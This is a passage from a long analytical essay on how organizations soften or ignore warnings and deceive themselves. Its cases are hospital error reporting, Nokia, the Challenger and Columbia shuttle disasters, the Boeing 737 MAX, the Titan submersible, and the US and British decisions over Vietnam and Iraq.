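A manager can also pass on a warning in a milder form. Suppose an engineer thinks a product has a 50 percent chance of failing, and each of five managers in turn reports four fifths of the risk he hears. The figure falls to 40 percent, then 32, 26, 20 and 16. If the chief executive would cancel the launch for any risk above 25 percent, she goes ahead. But if each manager had a four in five chance of repeating the engineer's figure exactly and otherwise said nothing, she would hear "50 percent" about a third of the time and cancel.

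Softening can therefore do more harm than losing some warnings altogether. It also makes the chief executive less likely to ask questions. She may wonder why if she hears nothing about the product's safety, but if she hears that the risk is 16 percent, she will probably assume that someone has looked into it. None of the managers needs to have lied, since each may honestly have thought the person below him was a little too gloomy.

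The chief executive could correct for this by tripling every figure she receives, but only if she knew how much each manager had softened it. If one department reported its risks accurately, tripling them would make its products look far more dangerous than they are, and its managers would soon learn to soften their reports too. Warnings can also get lost because of how an organization divides its work, even when no one softens or withholds them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, writing about NASA, calls this structural secrecy.

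### Better teams, more errors

Numbers can also mislead because people don't report their mistakes. In a study published in 1996, Amy Edmondson expected hospital units with better leadership and relationships to make fewer drug errors. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* explains that she found the opposite in eight units at two teaching hospitals. Over six months, investigators reviewed charts, visited the units and collected confidential reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days, with more in units whose members rated their nurse manager's coaching highly (a correlation of 0.74).

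Edmondson's explanation was that staff in the better units were more willing to report errors. The correlation between coaching and error rates supports this well. It was 0.79 for errors that came to light only because someone reported them, but 0.31, which was not statistically significant, for errors that also showed up in the charts. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, observed the units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, except for one unit.

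The study covered only eight units, though, and Edmondson acknowledges that she could not separate the errors people made from the ones investigators detected. The better units may have made fewer errors, more errors or about the same number. In Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, she says that units within the same hospital differed, and that the differences depended a lot on particular doctors and nurse managers.

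Error reports can mislead anyone who uses them to judge hospital units. Suppose one unit makes 20 errors and reports 80 percent of them, while another makes 30 and reports 20 percent. The first reports 16 errors and the second reports 6. A director who praises the second unit and criticizes the first will teach both to report less.

Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, defined psychological safety as a team's shared belief that it is safe to take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or asking for help. She measured it by asking people whether they agreed with statements such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team," and 427 people in 51 teams at an office furniture company answered. Teams with more psychological safety said they did more to learn, for example by seeking feedback and discussing errors, with a correlation of 0.80. The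 correlation was 0.60 when managers outside the team rated its learning, and that result is harder to explain by people giving cheerful answers to every question. Teams with more psychological safety also performed better, though this may be partly because success makes people feel safer.

Edmondson distinguishes psychological safety from cohesion. Friends may avoid disagreeing because they value the friendship, as in Janis's account of groupthink, whereas members of a psychologically safe team expect to keep the others' respect when they disagree.

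### Fear at Nokia

In 2007, Nokia made about half of the world's smartphones. By 2010 its share had fallen to 34 percent, and Apple, which launched the iPhone in 2007, had 16 percent. For *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, Vuori and Huy (2016) conducted 76 interviews between 2012 and 2014 with Nokia's managers and engineers, along with outside experts, to find out what had gone wrong.

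Nokia's leaders knew about the threat from the iPhone roughly a year before its launch, and a manager who worked closely with the chief executive recalled that the chief executive brought up touch screens at every executive meeting. Top managers feared competitors and shareholders, so they set tough deadlines and favored people who promised more. But middle managers mainly feared their superiors and other departments. One director expected to lose his job unless his unit overpromised, and another manager was afraid that top managers would shout at him if he mentioned problems.

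At Nokia, some middle managers staged demonstrations to fake progress or hid the results of bad usability tests. Others waited for someone else to mention a problem first. Top managers, none of whom was a software engineer, came to overestimate the company's technology. One executive vice president believed a touch-screen phone was almost ready when it was far behind schedule. Top managers also did not tell middle managers how serious the outside threat was, and some middle managers thought the iPhone was a bad phone.

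The interviews took place after Nokia had lost, when people may have found it easier to blame a frightening boss than their own mistakes. To check for this, Vuori and Huy compared different people's accounts of the same events and looked at internal documents. They presented their explanation to 23 interviewees, and 21 agreed. They also sent a summary to 331 managers and specifically invited disagreement. Only 37 replied, but 34 confirmed the main findings. This is good evidence that fear kept bad news from the top, but not that Nokia would have beaten Apple without that fear. Apple had been developing its operating system for years, while developers found Nokia's hard to work with.

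### Leaders who punish the messenger

A company in which people are afraid to report problems is not necessarily deceiving itself, since superiors who believe a faked demonstration have been lied to. Whether it is deceiving itself depends on why its leader hears so little bad news and what she concludes from that.

A chief executive who shouts at anyone who brings her a careless report, whether the news is good or bad, may frighten people into hiding their problems. But she isn't favoring any conclusion, and if she has no idea that they are hiding anything, she is misinformed rather than self-deceived. If she instead accepts every promise without checking it but demands proof for every warning, her wish for good news determines which reports reach her. She knows how she treats people who bring warnings, so she has reason to doubt that silence means all is well. If she ignores that reason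 because she wants to believe all is well, she is deceiving herself. The company is deceiving itself too if it relies on her belief while its own files contain test results that contradict it.

If an impatient boss retires and her staff continue to keep quiet under a more patient successor, the company may still be deceiving itself, as with the successors at the Post Office. But if employees keep quiet only out of loyalty to a colleague, or because they learned as children not to contradict people in authority, their silence doesn't come from an interest in the false belief, and the company is merely uninformed.

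Nokia's case has some features of self-deception. Top managers favored people who promised more, and Vuori and Huy conclude that fear biased how they interpreted middle managers' reports. But the top managers also knew little about software, so some of their optimism may have come from ignorance rather than self-deception.

### Getting people to speak up

Many later studies have found the same pattern as Edmondson. In 2017, Lance Frazier and colleagues combined 136 samples covering more than 22,000 people and found that those who felt psychologically safe shared more information. A 2021 meta-analysis by Elad Sherf, Michael Parke and Sofya Isaakyan suggests that safety is not enough. Psychological safety was more closely related to whether people withheld concerns, while the feeling of having an impact was more closely related to whether they spoke up. This fits the distinction between staying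 silent out of fear and staying silent because speaking up seems futile. But most of this research relies on surveys, so it can't show how much more staff would speak up if their company made them feel safer.

Experiments that try to change people's behavior are rarer, and training alone may do little. In 2016, Daniel Raemer and colleagues randomly assigned some of 71 practicing anesthesiologists to take a workshop on speaking up before a simulated operation. The workshop did not significantly affect whether they challenged the people they were working with.

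Changing how leaders listen may be more promising, but the evidence is thin. Vuori and Huy (2022), in *Regulating Top Managers' Emotions During Strategy Making*, followed Nokia from 2007 to 2013, as it moved from making phones to building networks. According to *Nokia had to weed out a culture of fear* (2018), the board enforced new norms for its discussions with top managers, had them develop many options instead of one, and pushed them to look at data that contradicted their gut feelings. Vuori and Huy think this increased trust and helped the company change. But they studied only one company, with no comparison, and falling sales had already made the bad news hard to ignore.

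Another remedy is to have warnings pass through fewer managers. If each manager passes on a warning four times in five, it has a 33 percent chance of getting through five managers and a 51 percent chance of getting through three. A separate channel to the board, like those some AI companies have set up for safety concerns, could help more. If it worked half the time, independently of the managers, a warning sent both ways would have a 66 percent chance of arriving, even with five managers. That assumes the employee uses both routes, but a quarter of Milliken's interviewees had kept quiet because they thought speaking up would change nothing.

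## Why do engineering organizations come to accept dangers they know about?

Organizations sometimes receive a warning and carry on anyway. On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets, letting hot gas escape. People at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had known for more than four years that gas was damaging these seals in flight. They had measured the damage, discussed it in meetings and kept launching.

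### Damage that became acceptable

Each joint in the shuttle's booster rockets had two O-rings, so that the second could seal the joint if the first failed. Hot gas wasn't supposed to touch either. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), a 1977 test showed that pressure opened the joint slightly, although the contractor, Thiokol, had calculated that pressure would close it. An engineer at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters for NASA, reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". His branch chief signed two memos making the same case, and the commission found no reply to either.

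Gas first burned an O-ring on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, and the review before the next launch did not cover the damage. By the end of 1982, Marshall had accepted that the second ring might not work once the joint had opened, so it reclassified the joint as a part without a reliable backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. NASA's rules required a backup, so a headquarters official signed a waiver in March 1983, about a week before the next launch. Two other managers indicated in interviews that he had approved it so the flight could go ahead, which he denied. Several managers went on assuming that the second ring would nearly always work.

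In early 1984, after gas had burned more rings, Thiokol calculated that the gas could eat away at most 0.090 inches of a ring. A ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in a laboratory test, so the margin was about 5 percent. In April 1985, a ring in a joint near a rocket's nozzle lost 0.171 inches, and gas damaged the second ring as well. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, placed a formal restriction on launches, then waived it for six flights in a row.

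Mulloy reasoned that the ring had never sealed properly and that a leak test at higher pressure would catch such faults. But the leak test blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. As NASA raised the test pressure on the nozzle joints, the share of flights that came back with damage there rose from 12 percent to 56 and then 88. Witnesses from NASA and Thiokol told the commission they had known that higher pressure could have this effect.

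Diane Vaughan's 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision* uses the term "normalization of deviance" for the process in which people gradually redefine a warning sign as acceptable because nothing has yet gone wrong.

### The night before the launch

On January 27, forecasters predicted that the next morning would be well below freezing. In the coldest launch so far, a year earlier, the seals had been at 53°F, and soot had blown past the first ring in several joints. Later in 1985, Thiokol tested how well an O-ring could follow the metal as a joint opened. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

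Thiokol's engineers explained their concerns in a conference call that evening, and Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April.

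Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager there, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers agreed to recommend a launch. Nobody told the officials with the final say that Thiokol had at first objected, and the shuttle launched the next morning with its seals at about 31°F.

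Lund later told the commission that his company had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that night he had found himself trying to prove that the motor would fail. He couldn't, because nobody had flown at such temperatures.

### The flights nobody counted

During the call, someone pointed out that soot had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F. The Rogers Commission concluded that the managers had compared only the flights with damaged seals, which ranged fairly evenly from 53°F to 75°F. Temperature then seems to make no difference. The pattern appears only after adding the flights without damage:

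| Temperature of the seals | Flights | Flights with damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature had no effect, there would be less than a half-percent chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage. The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley later reanalyzed the data and estimated that a launch at 31°F had at least a 13 percent chance of a catastrophic seal failure, and that waiting until 60°F would have cut the chance to about 2 percent.

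The missing flights look more like an honest mistake than self-deception, because leaving them out hurt the engineers' own case. Boisjoly badly wanted to show that cold was dangerous, but when NASA's managers asked him for more data, he said he had none beyond what he had presented. Neither organization had ever analyzed the full flight history in this way.

### One in a hundred

The physicist Richard Feynman wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle on any flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. By the managers' estimate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25.

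Managers replied that those rockets had carried no crew, and that for crewed flights NASA relied on engineering judgment instead of numerical probabilities. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes a former head of reliability at the agency as saying, "Statistics don't count for anything". Yet when Boisjoly gave his judgment about the cold, people on the call asked him to put a number on it.

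The 24 safe flights before Challenger couldn't show who was right. Even if the true risk was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of that many safe flights in a row was 79 percent. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights before retiring the fleet in 2011. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million.

Feynman also criticized officials for claiming a "safety factor of three" because erosion had gone only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed in tests. He compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The beam shouldn't crack at all, so the bridge has no safety factor. The formula officials used to predict erosion was also flawed, because some of the data points it was based on were twice as high as its predictions.

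Richard Feynman suggested two reasons why NASA's managers estimated the risk of losing a space shuttle to be so low. They may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's success to protect its funding, or they may have sincerely believed the estimate because they communicated so badly with their engineers.

### Why they launched

The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position "to accommodate a major customer", but pressure to keep to the schedule doesn't fully explain the launch. Suppose losing a shuttle is 1,000 times as bad as a delay. Even a manager who cared nothing for the crew would then launch only if he thought the chance of disaster was below 1 in 1,000. Knowingly launching at anything like 13 percent would have been absurd, so we still need to explain why the managers thought the risk was so small.

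The evidence suggests they did think so. According to the commission, neither Thiokol's management nor Marshall's project managers seem to have considered damage to the seals a critical risk. They defended their reasoning in front of dozens of people and put it in writing. Hardy's refusal to overrule the contractor would also be odd in someone determined to launch, although a cynic could say he wanted someone else to take responsibility.

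The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers thinks people deceive themselves to deceive others more convincingly, and he extends the idea to NASA. After the moon landings, the agency had to justify its budget, so it sold the shuttle as cheap, frequent and safe. Leaders who had to make this case to Congress did not want to hear evidence against it. The safety unit should have told them about problems, but instead it worked to keep bad news from them.

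Some of the record fits this account. In February 1985, an 18-page analysis that named cold as a risk had been cut to one page, with no mention of temperature, by the time it reached the top review. John Young, the chief of the Astronaut Office, called the joint's seal "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about". But project managers like Mulloy, not the safety unit, controlled what went up the chain. The commission, which titled its chapter on safety staff "The Silent Safety Program", found that nobody had thought to invite any of them to the conference call, so they can't have suppressed what the engineers said there.

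In August 1985, Marshall and Thiokol briefed officials at NASA headquarters on every known case of seal damage. The commission thought the briefing was detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight, but Marshall and Thiokol also told the officials it was safe to keep flying.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes Vaughan's explanation that the people who approved the launch were competent and sincerely thought it was safe, because their organization had given them information and ways of thinking that supported this belief. No one had to hide anything, since structural secrecy was enough to keep some of the bad news from the top. The best evidence for her view is Boisjoly's testimony that he had been comfortable with flying in normal conditions, because tests showed that the second ring could seal in the first fraction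 of a second after ignition. If even the launch's fiercest opponent had come to accept some damage, management can't simply have tricked people into accepting it.

Her account works less well where people did not follow the rules. NASA required Marshall to report launch restrictions to the next level up, but Marshall did not. In December 1985, a Thiokol engineer named Brian Russell recommended closing the O-ring problem in the tracking system, although a task force was still looking for a solution. When the commission's chairman asked why, Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Someone recorded the problem as closed five days before Challenger flew, and Mulloy called the entry a clerical error.

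Sincerity doesn't rule out self-deception either, if a motive distorted how the managers handled the evidence. Barkett and colleagues, who are mainly concerned with AI companies, suggest distinguishing honest learning from drift by checking whether an organization changes its rules in response to new safety information or in response to competitive pressure. If the two managers who linked the 1983 waiver to the launch close to its signing were right, the waiver looks more like drift.

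On the night before the launch, the managers also asked the engineers to prove that the seals would fail, but accepted much weaker evidence that they would hold. Thiokol's final case for launching included the claim that the second ring would seal if the first did not, although NASA had ruled more than three years earlier that nobody could count on this. The managers did have some support from two laboratory tests at 30°F in which rings had sealed, though the tests did not use an actual joint.

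Vaughan's theory seems to explain best how each step could look reasonable, while Trivers better explains why the steps kept going in the same direction. If both are right, NASA deceived itself even though several of its members did not deceive themselves. Jesse Moore, who ran the final review, knew nothing about Thiokol's objections or the restriction on launches. Like the Post Office managers who inherited a reassuring file, he believed what the papers in front of him supported.

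### Columbia

In *NASA, Morton Thiokol Must Rethink Risk*, written in 1987 or later, Boisjoly argued that neither organization had yet rethought risk adequately. On February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth, and again all seven astronauts died. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing, which let in hot gas during re-entry.

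The Columbia accident closely resembled Challenger. NASA's original requirements did not allow debris to hit the shuttle, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had come off on more than 80 percent of the flights with usable photographs. Because the shuttles kept returning safely, managers began treating the damage as a maintenance problem. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the wing, and managers turned them down. The board found that the engineers had to prove there was a danger, much as Lund had. It concluded that NASA's culture and structure had done as much to cause the accident as the foam.

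The board called for an independent technical authority to control safety requirements, grant every waiver and decide what counts as an anomaly. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would not be responsible for schedules or costs. Under this arrangement, Mulloy could not have waived a restriction he had imposed.

Columbia isn't an entirely independent test of Vaughan's theory, because she testified to the accident board and helped write its report. The case also counts against the idea that safety staff always protect their leaders from bad news. In *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, a risk analyst whom NASA invited to study the shuttle in 1988 recalls that the head of the agency's mission-safety office was already worried about the shuttle's heat-protection tiles. Foam hit a different part of the heat shield in 2003, but NASA had been warned to take damage to the shield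 seriously.

### The 737 MAX

An independent authority can also gradually come to accept known dangers. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On each plane, a faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was pointing too steeply upward, and a software system called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down.

Boeing had put larger engines on an old design to compete with Airbus, and MCAS compensated for their effect on how the plane handled. Engineers first meant MCAS to act only in rare situations, but Boeing then gave it more power to move the plane's tail while letting it rely on one sensor at a time. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company told regulators that the system's good record on a military tanker was sufficient evidence of its safety. But the tanker's version compared readings from two sensors.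 Citing an earlier success without checking that the conditions are the same is much like citing warm launches as evidence that a cold one will be safe.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, had let Boeing employees do much of the safety analysis on its behalf. A House committee's report in 2020 found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts at Boeing's request. It also found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS went wrong in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing continued to assume that pilots would react within about four seconds.

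This is a good candidate for self-deception, because the company had evidence against its assumption and a strong motive to keep it. It had promised at least one airline a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training. But there was also plain deception. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted the only one to stand trial. The drift of standards that Vaughan describes may explain the reliance on one sensor, but not the false information given to the FAA.

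The FAA's response to the first crash was different again. The agency estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, and it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Whatever else was wrong with that decision, the agency's own figures showed the danger.

### Titan

On June 18, 2023, the submersible Titan imploded on a dive to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people on board. One of them was Stockton Rush, chief executive of OceanGate, which built and operated the submersible. Titan had an experimental carbon-fiber hull, and OceanGate never had it independently certified. The company relied partly on sensors meant to detect hull damage in time to turn back.

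The US Coast Guard's investigation board concluded in its 2025 report that the Titan submersible disaster was preventable. After a dive in July 2022, people on board heard a loud bang, and the sensors' readings then changed. The board interpreted the change as a sign that the layers of the hull were separating. OceanGate did not investigate it properly and used the hull again the next year. The board also found that the company had used firings and threats of firing to keep staff from raising concerns.

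Rush can hardly have thought that the hull was about to fail, because he got into it. That makes self-deception more plausible in his case than in that of a manager who risks other people's lives, though he may have knowingly taken a chance. But OceanGate doesn't fit Vaughan's theory very well. In her account, people follow the rules of a culture that has changed around them. Rush rejected the industry's rules and got rid of people who defended them, so he is closer to the chief executive who accepts promises but demands proof of every warning.

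### The disasters that never happened

All four cases are famous because people died, and this limits what they can teach. Suppose that 1,000 organizations run dangerous equipment, and that 16 of them have a disaster. Investigators discover that 9 of the 16 had gradually come to accept warning signs. Whether such drift is dangerous depends on how many of the other organizations did the same:

| | Organizations that drifted | Their disasters | Organizations that did not | Their disasters |
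|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift is dangerous | 300 | 9 (3%) | 700 | 7 (1%) |
| Drift makes little difference | 600 | 9 (1.5%) | 400 | 7 (1.75%) |

Anyone who studies only the 16 disasters will see the same thing in both situations. Even if drift triples the risk, 97 percent of the organizations that drift do not have a disaster.

Kroll and colleagues observe that people often knew beforehand about the hazards behind famous disasters, but engineers also know about many hazards that never hurt anyone. The official who signed the 1983 waiver recalled that the booster had seemed "one of the least worrisome things" in the program. Accepting an unexpected result is often right, because a prototype's first flights are bound to reveal behavior that nobody predicted, and engineers can't change the design every time.

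Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in every industry it covered, from oil to health care. Such drift is therefore common, but if it is also common in organizations that never have a disaster, it is a weaker predictor of disaster. Barkett and colleagues concede that the full evidence becomes available only after a failure, and that accident cases can't show how often drift leads to an accident.

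The shuttle partly avoids the problem because it flew many times under much the same management. In December 1988, on the second flight after Challenger, debris damaged hundreds of Atlantis's heat-shield tiles and knocked one off, but the crew landed safely. Big Think discusses whether the 87 safe flights in a row after Challenger were due to better safety or just luck. A shuttle with a 1 in 100 chance of failure on each flight would complete that many safely 42 percent of the time.

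If investigators studied near misses like this one as thoroughly as they study disasters, they could learn how often organizations accept a danger without having an accident. The Challenger launch could itself have ended as a near miss. If the 13 percent estimate is about right, the shuttle had a good chance of surviving the cold that morning. Its managers would then probably have cited the flight as further evidence that the seals were safe.

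## Do governments deceive themselves into war?

In 1967 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara ordered a secret history of how the United States had come to fight in Vietnam. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who had worked on it, gave it to the press in 1971, and it became known as the Pentagon Papers.

The philosopher Hannah Arendt, who wrote about the papers that year in The New York Review of Books, was struck by how accurate the secret intelligence had been. In 1964 President Johnson asked whether the rest of Southeast Asia would fall to communism if Laos and South Vietnam did. The CIA answered that no other country was likely to fall quickly, except perhaps Cambodia. In 1961 the intelligence agencies estimated that 80 to 90 percent of the guerrillas in South Vietnam were local recruits who relied little on outside supplies. Officials still reasoned as if countries fell like dominoes, and they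 later bombed North Vietnam partly on the theory that cutting off outside support would end the revolt.

Arendt thought liars often end up believing their own lies, but that in Vietnam "the deceivers started with self-deception". Officials were so sure they could win people over that they took success for granted and ignored the public's continued doubt. The Quincy Institute's *The Self-Deceived Deceivers of War* (2023) applies her idea to Iraq but reverses her order, describing officials who sold the war first and believed their own untruths afterward. The order matters because people who deceive themselves first can mislead the public without lying.

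Arendt also thought self-deception was only part of the explanation. The government had recruited analysts from universities and think tanks, whom she called the "problem-solvers", and they knew the facts but replaced them with calculations. In 1965 one of them, John McNaughton, put the war's purpose at 70 percent avoiding a humiliating defeat, 20 percent keeping South Vietnam out of Chinese hands and 10 percent giving its people a better life. If the aim was to look powerful, the facts about Vietnam hardly mattered, and people have no need to deceive themselves about facts they don't care about.

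She suggested that the intelligence analysts got things right because they were under no pressure to produce good news. Army officers in the field, by contrast, wrote the progress reports on which their superiors judged them. Leaders regularly received bad news from the analysts, but it had no influence on their decisions, whereas at Nokia bad news never reached the top.

Secrecy made it harder for officials to learn from people without clearances. In late 1968 Ellsberg warned Henry Kissinger, who was about to join the government, that his new security clearances would make him "incapable of learning from most people in the world." In the passage, quoted in Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* (2010), Ellsberg says that an official with secret information listens to an expert and wonders whether the expert would say the same if he had it too. This becomes so tiring that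 the official stops listening.

This need not be self-deception, since an official might stop listening without wanting any particular belief to be true. But he loses people who could correct him, and Arendt noted that the Pentagon Papers contained little that newspaper readers didn't already know. In *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (2006) proposes testing how much secrets help by comparing the intelligence agencies' record with that of informed observers who have no access to classified information.

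### The Gulf of Tonkin

On August 2, 1964, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked an American destroyer, the Maddox, in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two nights later the Maddox and a second destroyer reported another attack, which had not happened. Within hours, President Johnson ordered the first American airstrikes on North Vietnam (Moïse, 2019, *Tonkin Gulf and the Escalation of the Vietnam War*). On August 7 Congress authorized him to take "all necessary measures" against further aggression, and he later cited this as authority for escalating the war.

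Anna Elisabetta Galeotti treats the episode as self-deception that served deception. Galeotti (2018), in *Johnson and the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution*, starts from the administration's existing plans to escalate. In her reading, officials believed in the attack because it gave them the opportunity they wanted. Johnson also faced an election in three months and did not want to look weak. Different people took the steps:

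| | Evidence against an attack | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| The crews | Nobody on the Maddox saw an enemy boat | Took radar and sonar signals for boats and torpedoes |
| Captain John Herrick, in command of both ships | The same, once he reviewed the action | Reported his doubts and asked for a search by air in the morning |
| McNamara | Herrick's doubts | Took an intercepted message as proof of the attack |
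| Johnson | Perhaps none that reached him | Ordered airstrikes that night |

The crews had good reason to expect another attack and made an honest error, which Herrick began to correct. But by the time his doubts reached Washington, the Pentagon had released details of the battle and officials had promised a strong response, according to an account quoted on the blog Isegoria. The intercepted message in which a North Vietnamese boat seemed to report the fight probably described the clash of August 2. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency, later found that its analysts had left most of the relevant intercepts out of their reports. The omitted intercepts suggested that no attack had happened.

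McNamara therefore had a motive to settle the doubts quickly, and he chose the evidence that did so. Whether Johnson deceived himself depends on what he knew. Porter argues in *The Real Tonkin Gulf Deception Wasn't by Lyndon Johnson* that McNamara withheld Herrick's doubts from the president. If so, McNamara misled Johnson, but the administration as a whole still acted against evidence it held.

Some of what officials said was false. On August 6 McNamara told Congress that the navy "played absolutely no part in" any South Vietnamese raids on the North's coast. The National Security Archive calls it a fiction that the raids were a South Vietnamese enterprise. Galeotti thinks officials who sincerely believe in an attack may feel they are only embellishing the truth when they lie about the details. This is plausible for exaggerations about the battle, but not for McNamara's denial about the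 raids, which he knew was untrue.

George Ball, a senior State Department official, recalled that within days Johnson said the sailors had probably been shooting at flying fish. If Ball remembered correctly, Johnson did not hold the belief for long, and he no longer trusted the basis for the resolution when he relied on it in 1965.

### Iraq's missing weapons

In March 2003 the United States, Britain and several allies invaded Iraq, saying that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. They found no stockpiles. A British government dossier from September 2002 had also claimed that Iraq could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes of an order. Four major inquiries examined what had gone wrong:

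| Inquiry | On the intelligence | On political leaders |
|---|---|---|
| US Senate Intelligence Committee, July 2004 | Analysts overstated most of the main judgments or lacked the evidence for them, partly through groupthink | Found no evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their judgments |
| Butler review, Britain, July 2004 | The evidence was thinner than the dossier implied, and the 45-minute claim needed an explanation of what it referred to | Found no deliberate distortion |
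| US presidential commission, March 2005 | The agencies were wrong in almost all their judgments about the weapons | Found that no analyst had changed a judgment under pressure, but had no authority to examine how leaders used the intelligence |
| Chilcot inquiry, Britain, July 2016 | Nobody properly challenged the flawed intelligence | Prime Minister Tony Blair presented the threat with unjustified certainty, and Britain went to war before exhausting peaceful options |

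Jervis thinks these investigations relied too much on hindsight, though his review came before Chilcot's. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and hidden weapons programs from inspectors in the 1990s, so it was reasonable to suspect it still had them. The analysts' mistake was failing to test this assumption against alternatives or to take negative evidence seriously.

An example with invented numbers shows how much an assumption about concealment can matter. Suppose an analyst is 90 percent sure that Iraq has weapons, and thinks that a round of inspections would miss them half the time if they existed. After four independent rounds that find nothing, she should be only 36 percent sure. But if she assumes that Iraq can hide everything, she expects inspectors to find nothing, so she stays 90 percent sure however many sites they search. United Nations inspectors had visited hundreds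 of sites by the time of the invasion.

Agency procedures helped the assumption survive. Jervis notes that a CIA analyst assigned to a new subject starts by reading her office's finished assessments instead of the raw reports. Like the Post Office successors who inherited a reassuring file, she may honestly adopt a conclusion without seeing how weak its basis is. Before the war, the CIA also sent relatives of Iraqi scientists to question them, but did not pass on the relatives' reports that Iraq had abandoned its programs.

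Jervis's evidence suggests that many analysts had no motive to deceive themselves, which would make their mistake an honest error. One of the few dissenters was the French president, Jacques Chirac, who remarked that intelligence services "intoxicate each other", though France's own intelligence service also suspected that Iraq had weapons. Since governments that opposed the war shared the suspicion, a wish to invade can't be the main reason people held it. That wish could still explain why leaders became so certain.

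### Lies about certainty

Mearsheimer argues in *Why Leaders Lie* that President George W. Bush's administration told four major lies before the Iraq War. Officials claimed to know with complete certainty that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and to have foolproof evidence that Saddam was closely allied with Osama bin Laden. They falsely implied that Saddam shared responsibility for the attacks of September 11, 2001, and they said they were open to a peaceful solution when they had already decided on war.

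Mearsheimer's first charge could be true even if officials believed in the weapons, because someone who thinks a claim is probably true still lies if she says she is certain of it. But officials may instead have deceived themselves, if their wish for war made doubtful evidence seem conclusive. To tell which happened, we would need to know how sure they were in private.

Galeotti argues that if leaders had known there were no weapons, they could have planted some or avoided the humiliating public searches for them. Jervis notes that American forces did not search carefully as they advanced, although terrorists could have seized any stockpiles. This suggests less confidence that the weapons existed, but Jervis attributes it to incompetence and assumes that the administration believed its claims. Galeotti's argument makes it unlikely that leaders knew the weapons did not exist, but it does not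 answer Mearsheimer's charge, since leaders who were only fairly sure the weapons existed would have searched too.

The same dispute continues in Britain. Prospect's *Lies, spin and deceit* (2006) defends Blair's integrity but not his judgment. *Report X Marks the Spot* (Herring and Robinson, 2014) compares the September dossier with the intelligence in detail and concludes that officials deliberately deceived the public through omission and distortion.

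Brian Jones, the chief specialist on these weapons in Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff, gave a firsthand account in *Failing Intelligence*. The Federation of American Scientists summarizes the book as a record of mostly unsuccessful attempts to moderate the government's claims. When Jones and his colleagues objected to the dossier's wording, their superiors told them that a new report, too secret for them to see, answered their concerns. MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, later withdrew that report because its source was unreliable. The Butler review judged that the experts should have seen it.

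This is close to what Ellsberg had described to Kissinger, because people with a secret stopped listening to someone who knew more about the subject. The official findings that nobody had pressed analysts into changing their minds do not cover a case like this one, in which Jones kept his view and the government published the claims anyway.

### Warnings of attack

Leaders can also miss a real threat. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on October 6, 1973, after Israeli military intelligence had judged war unlikely. It relied on an assumption Israelis later called "the Concept", that Egypt would not fight until it had long-range aircraft and missiles that could hit Israeli airfields, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. This was a reasonable reading of Egyptian policy until 1972, when President Anwar Sadat changed the policy and decided on a limited war.

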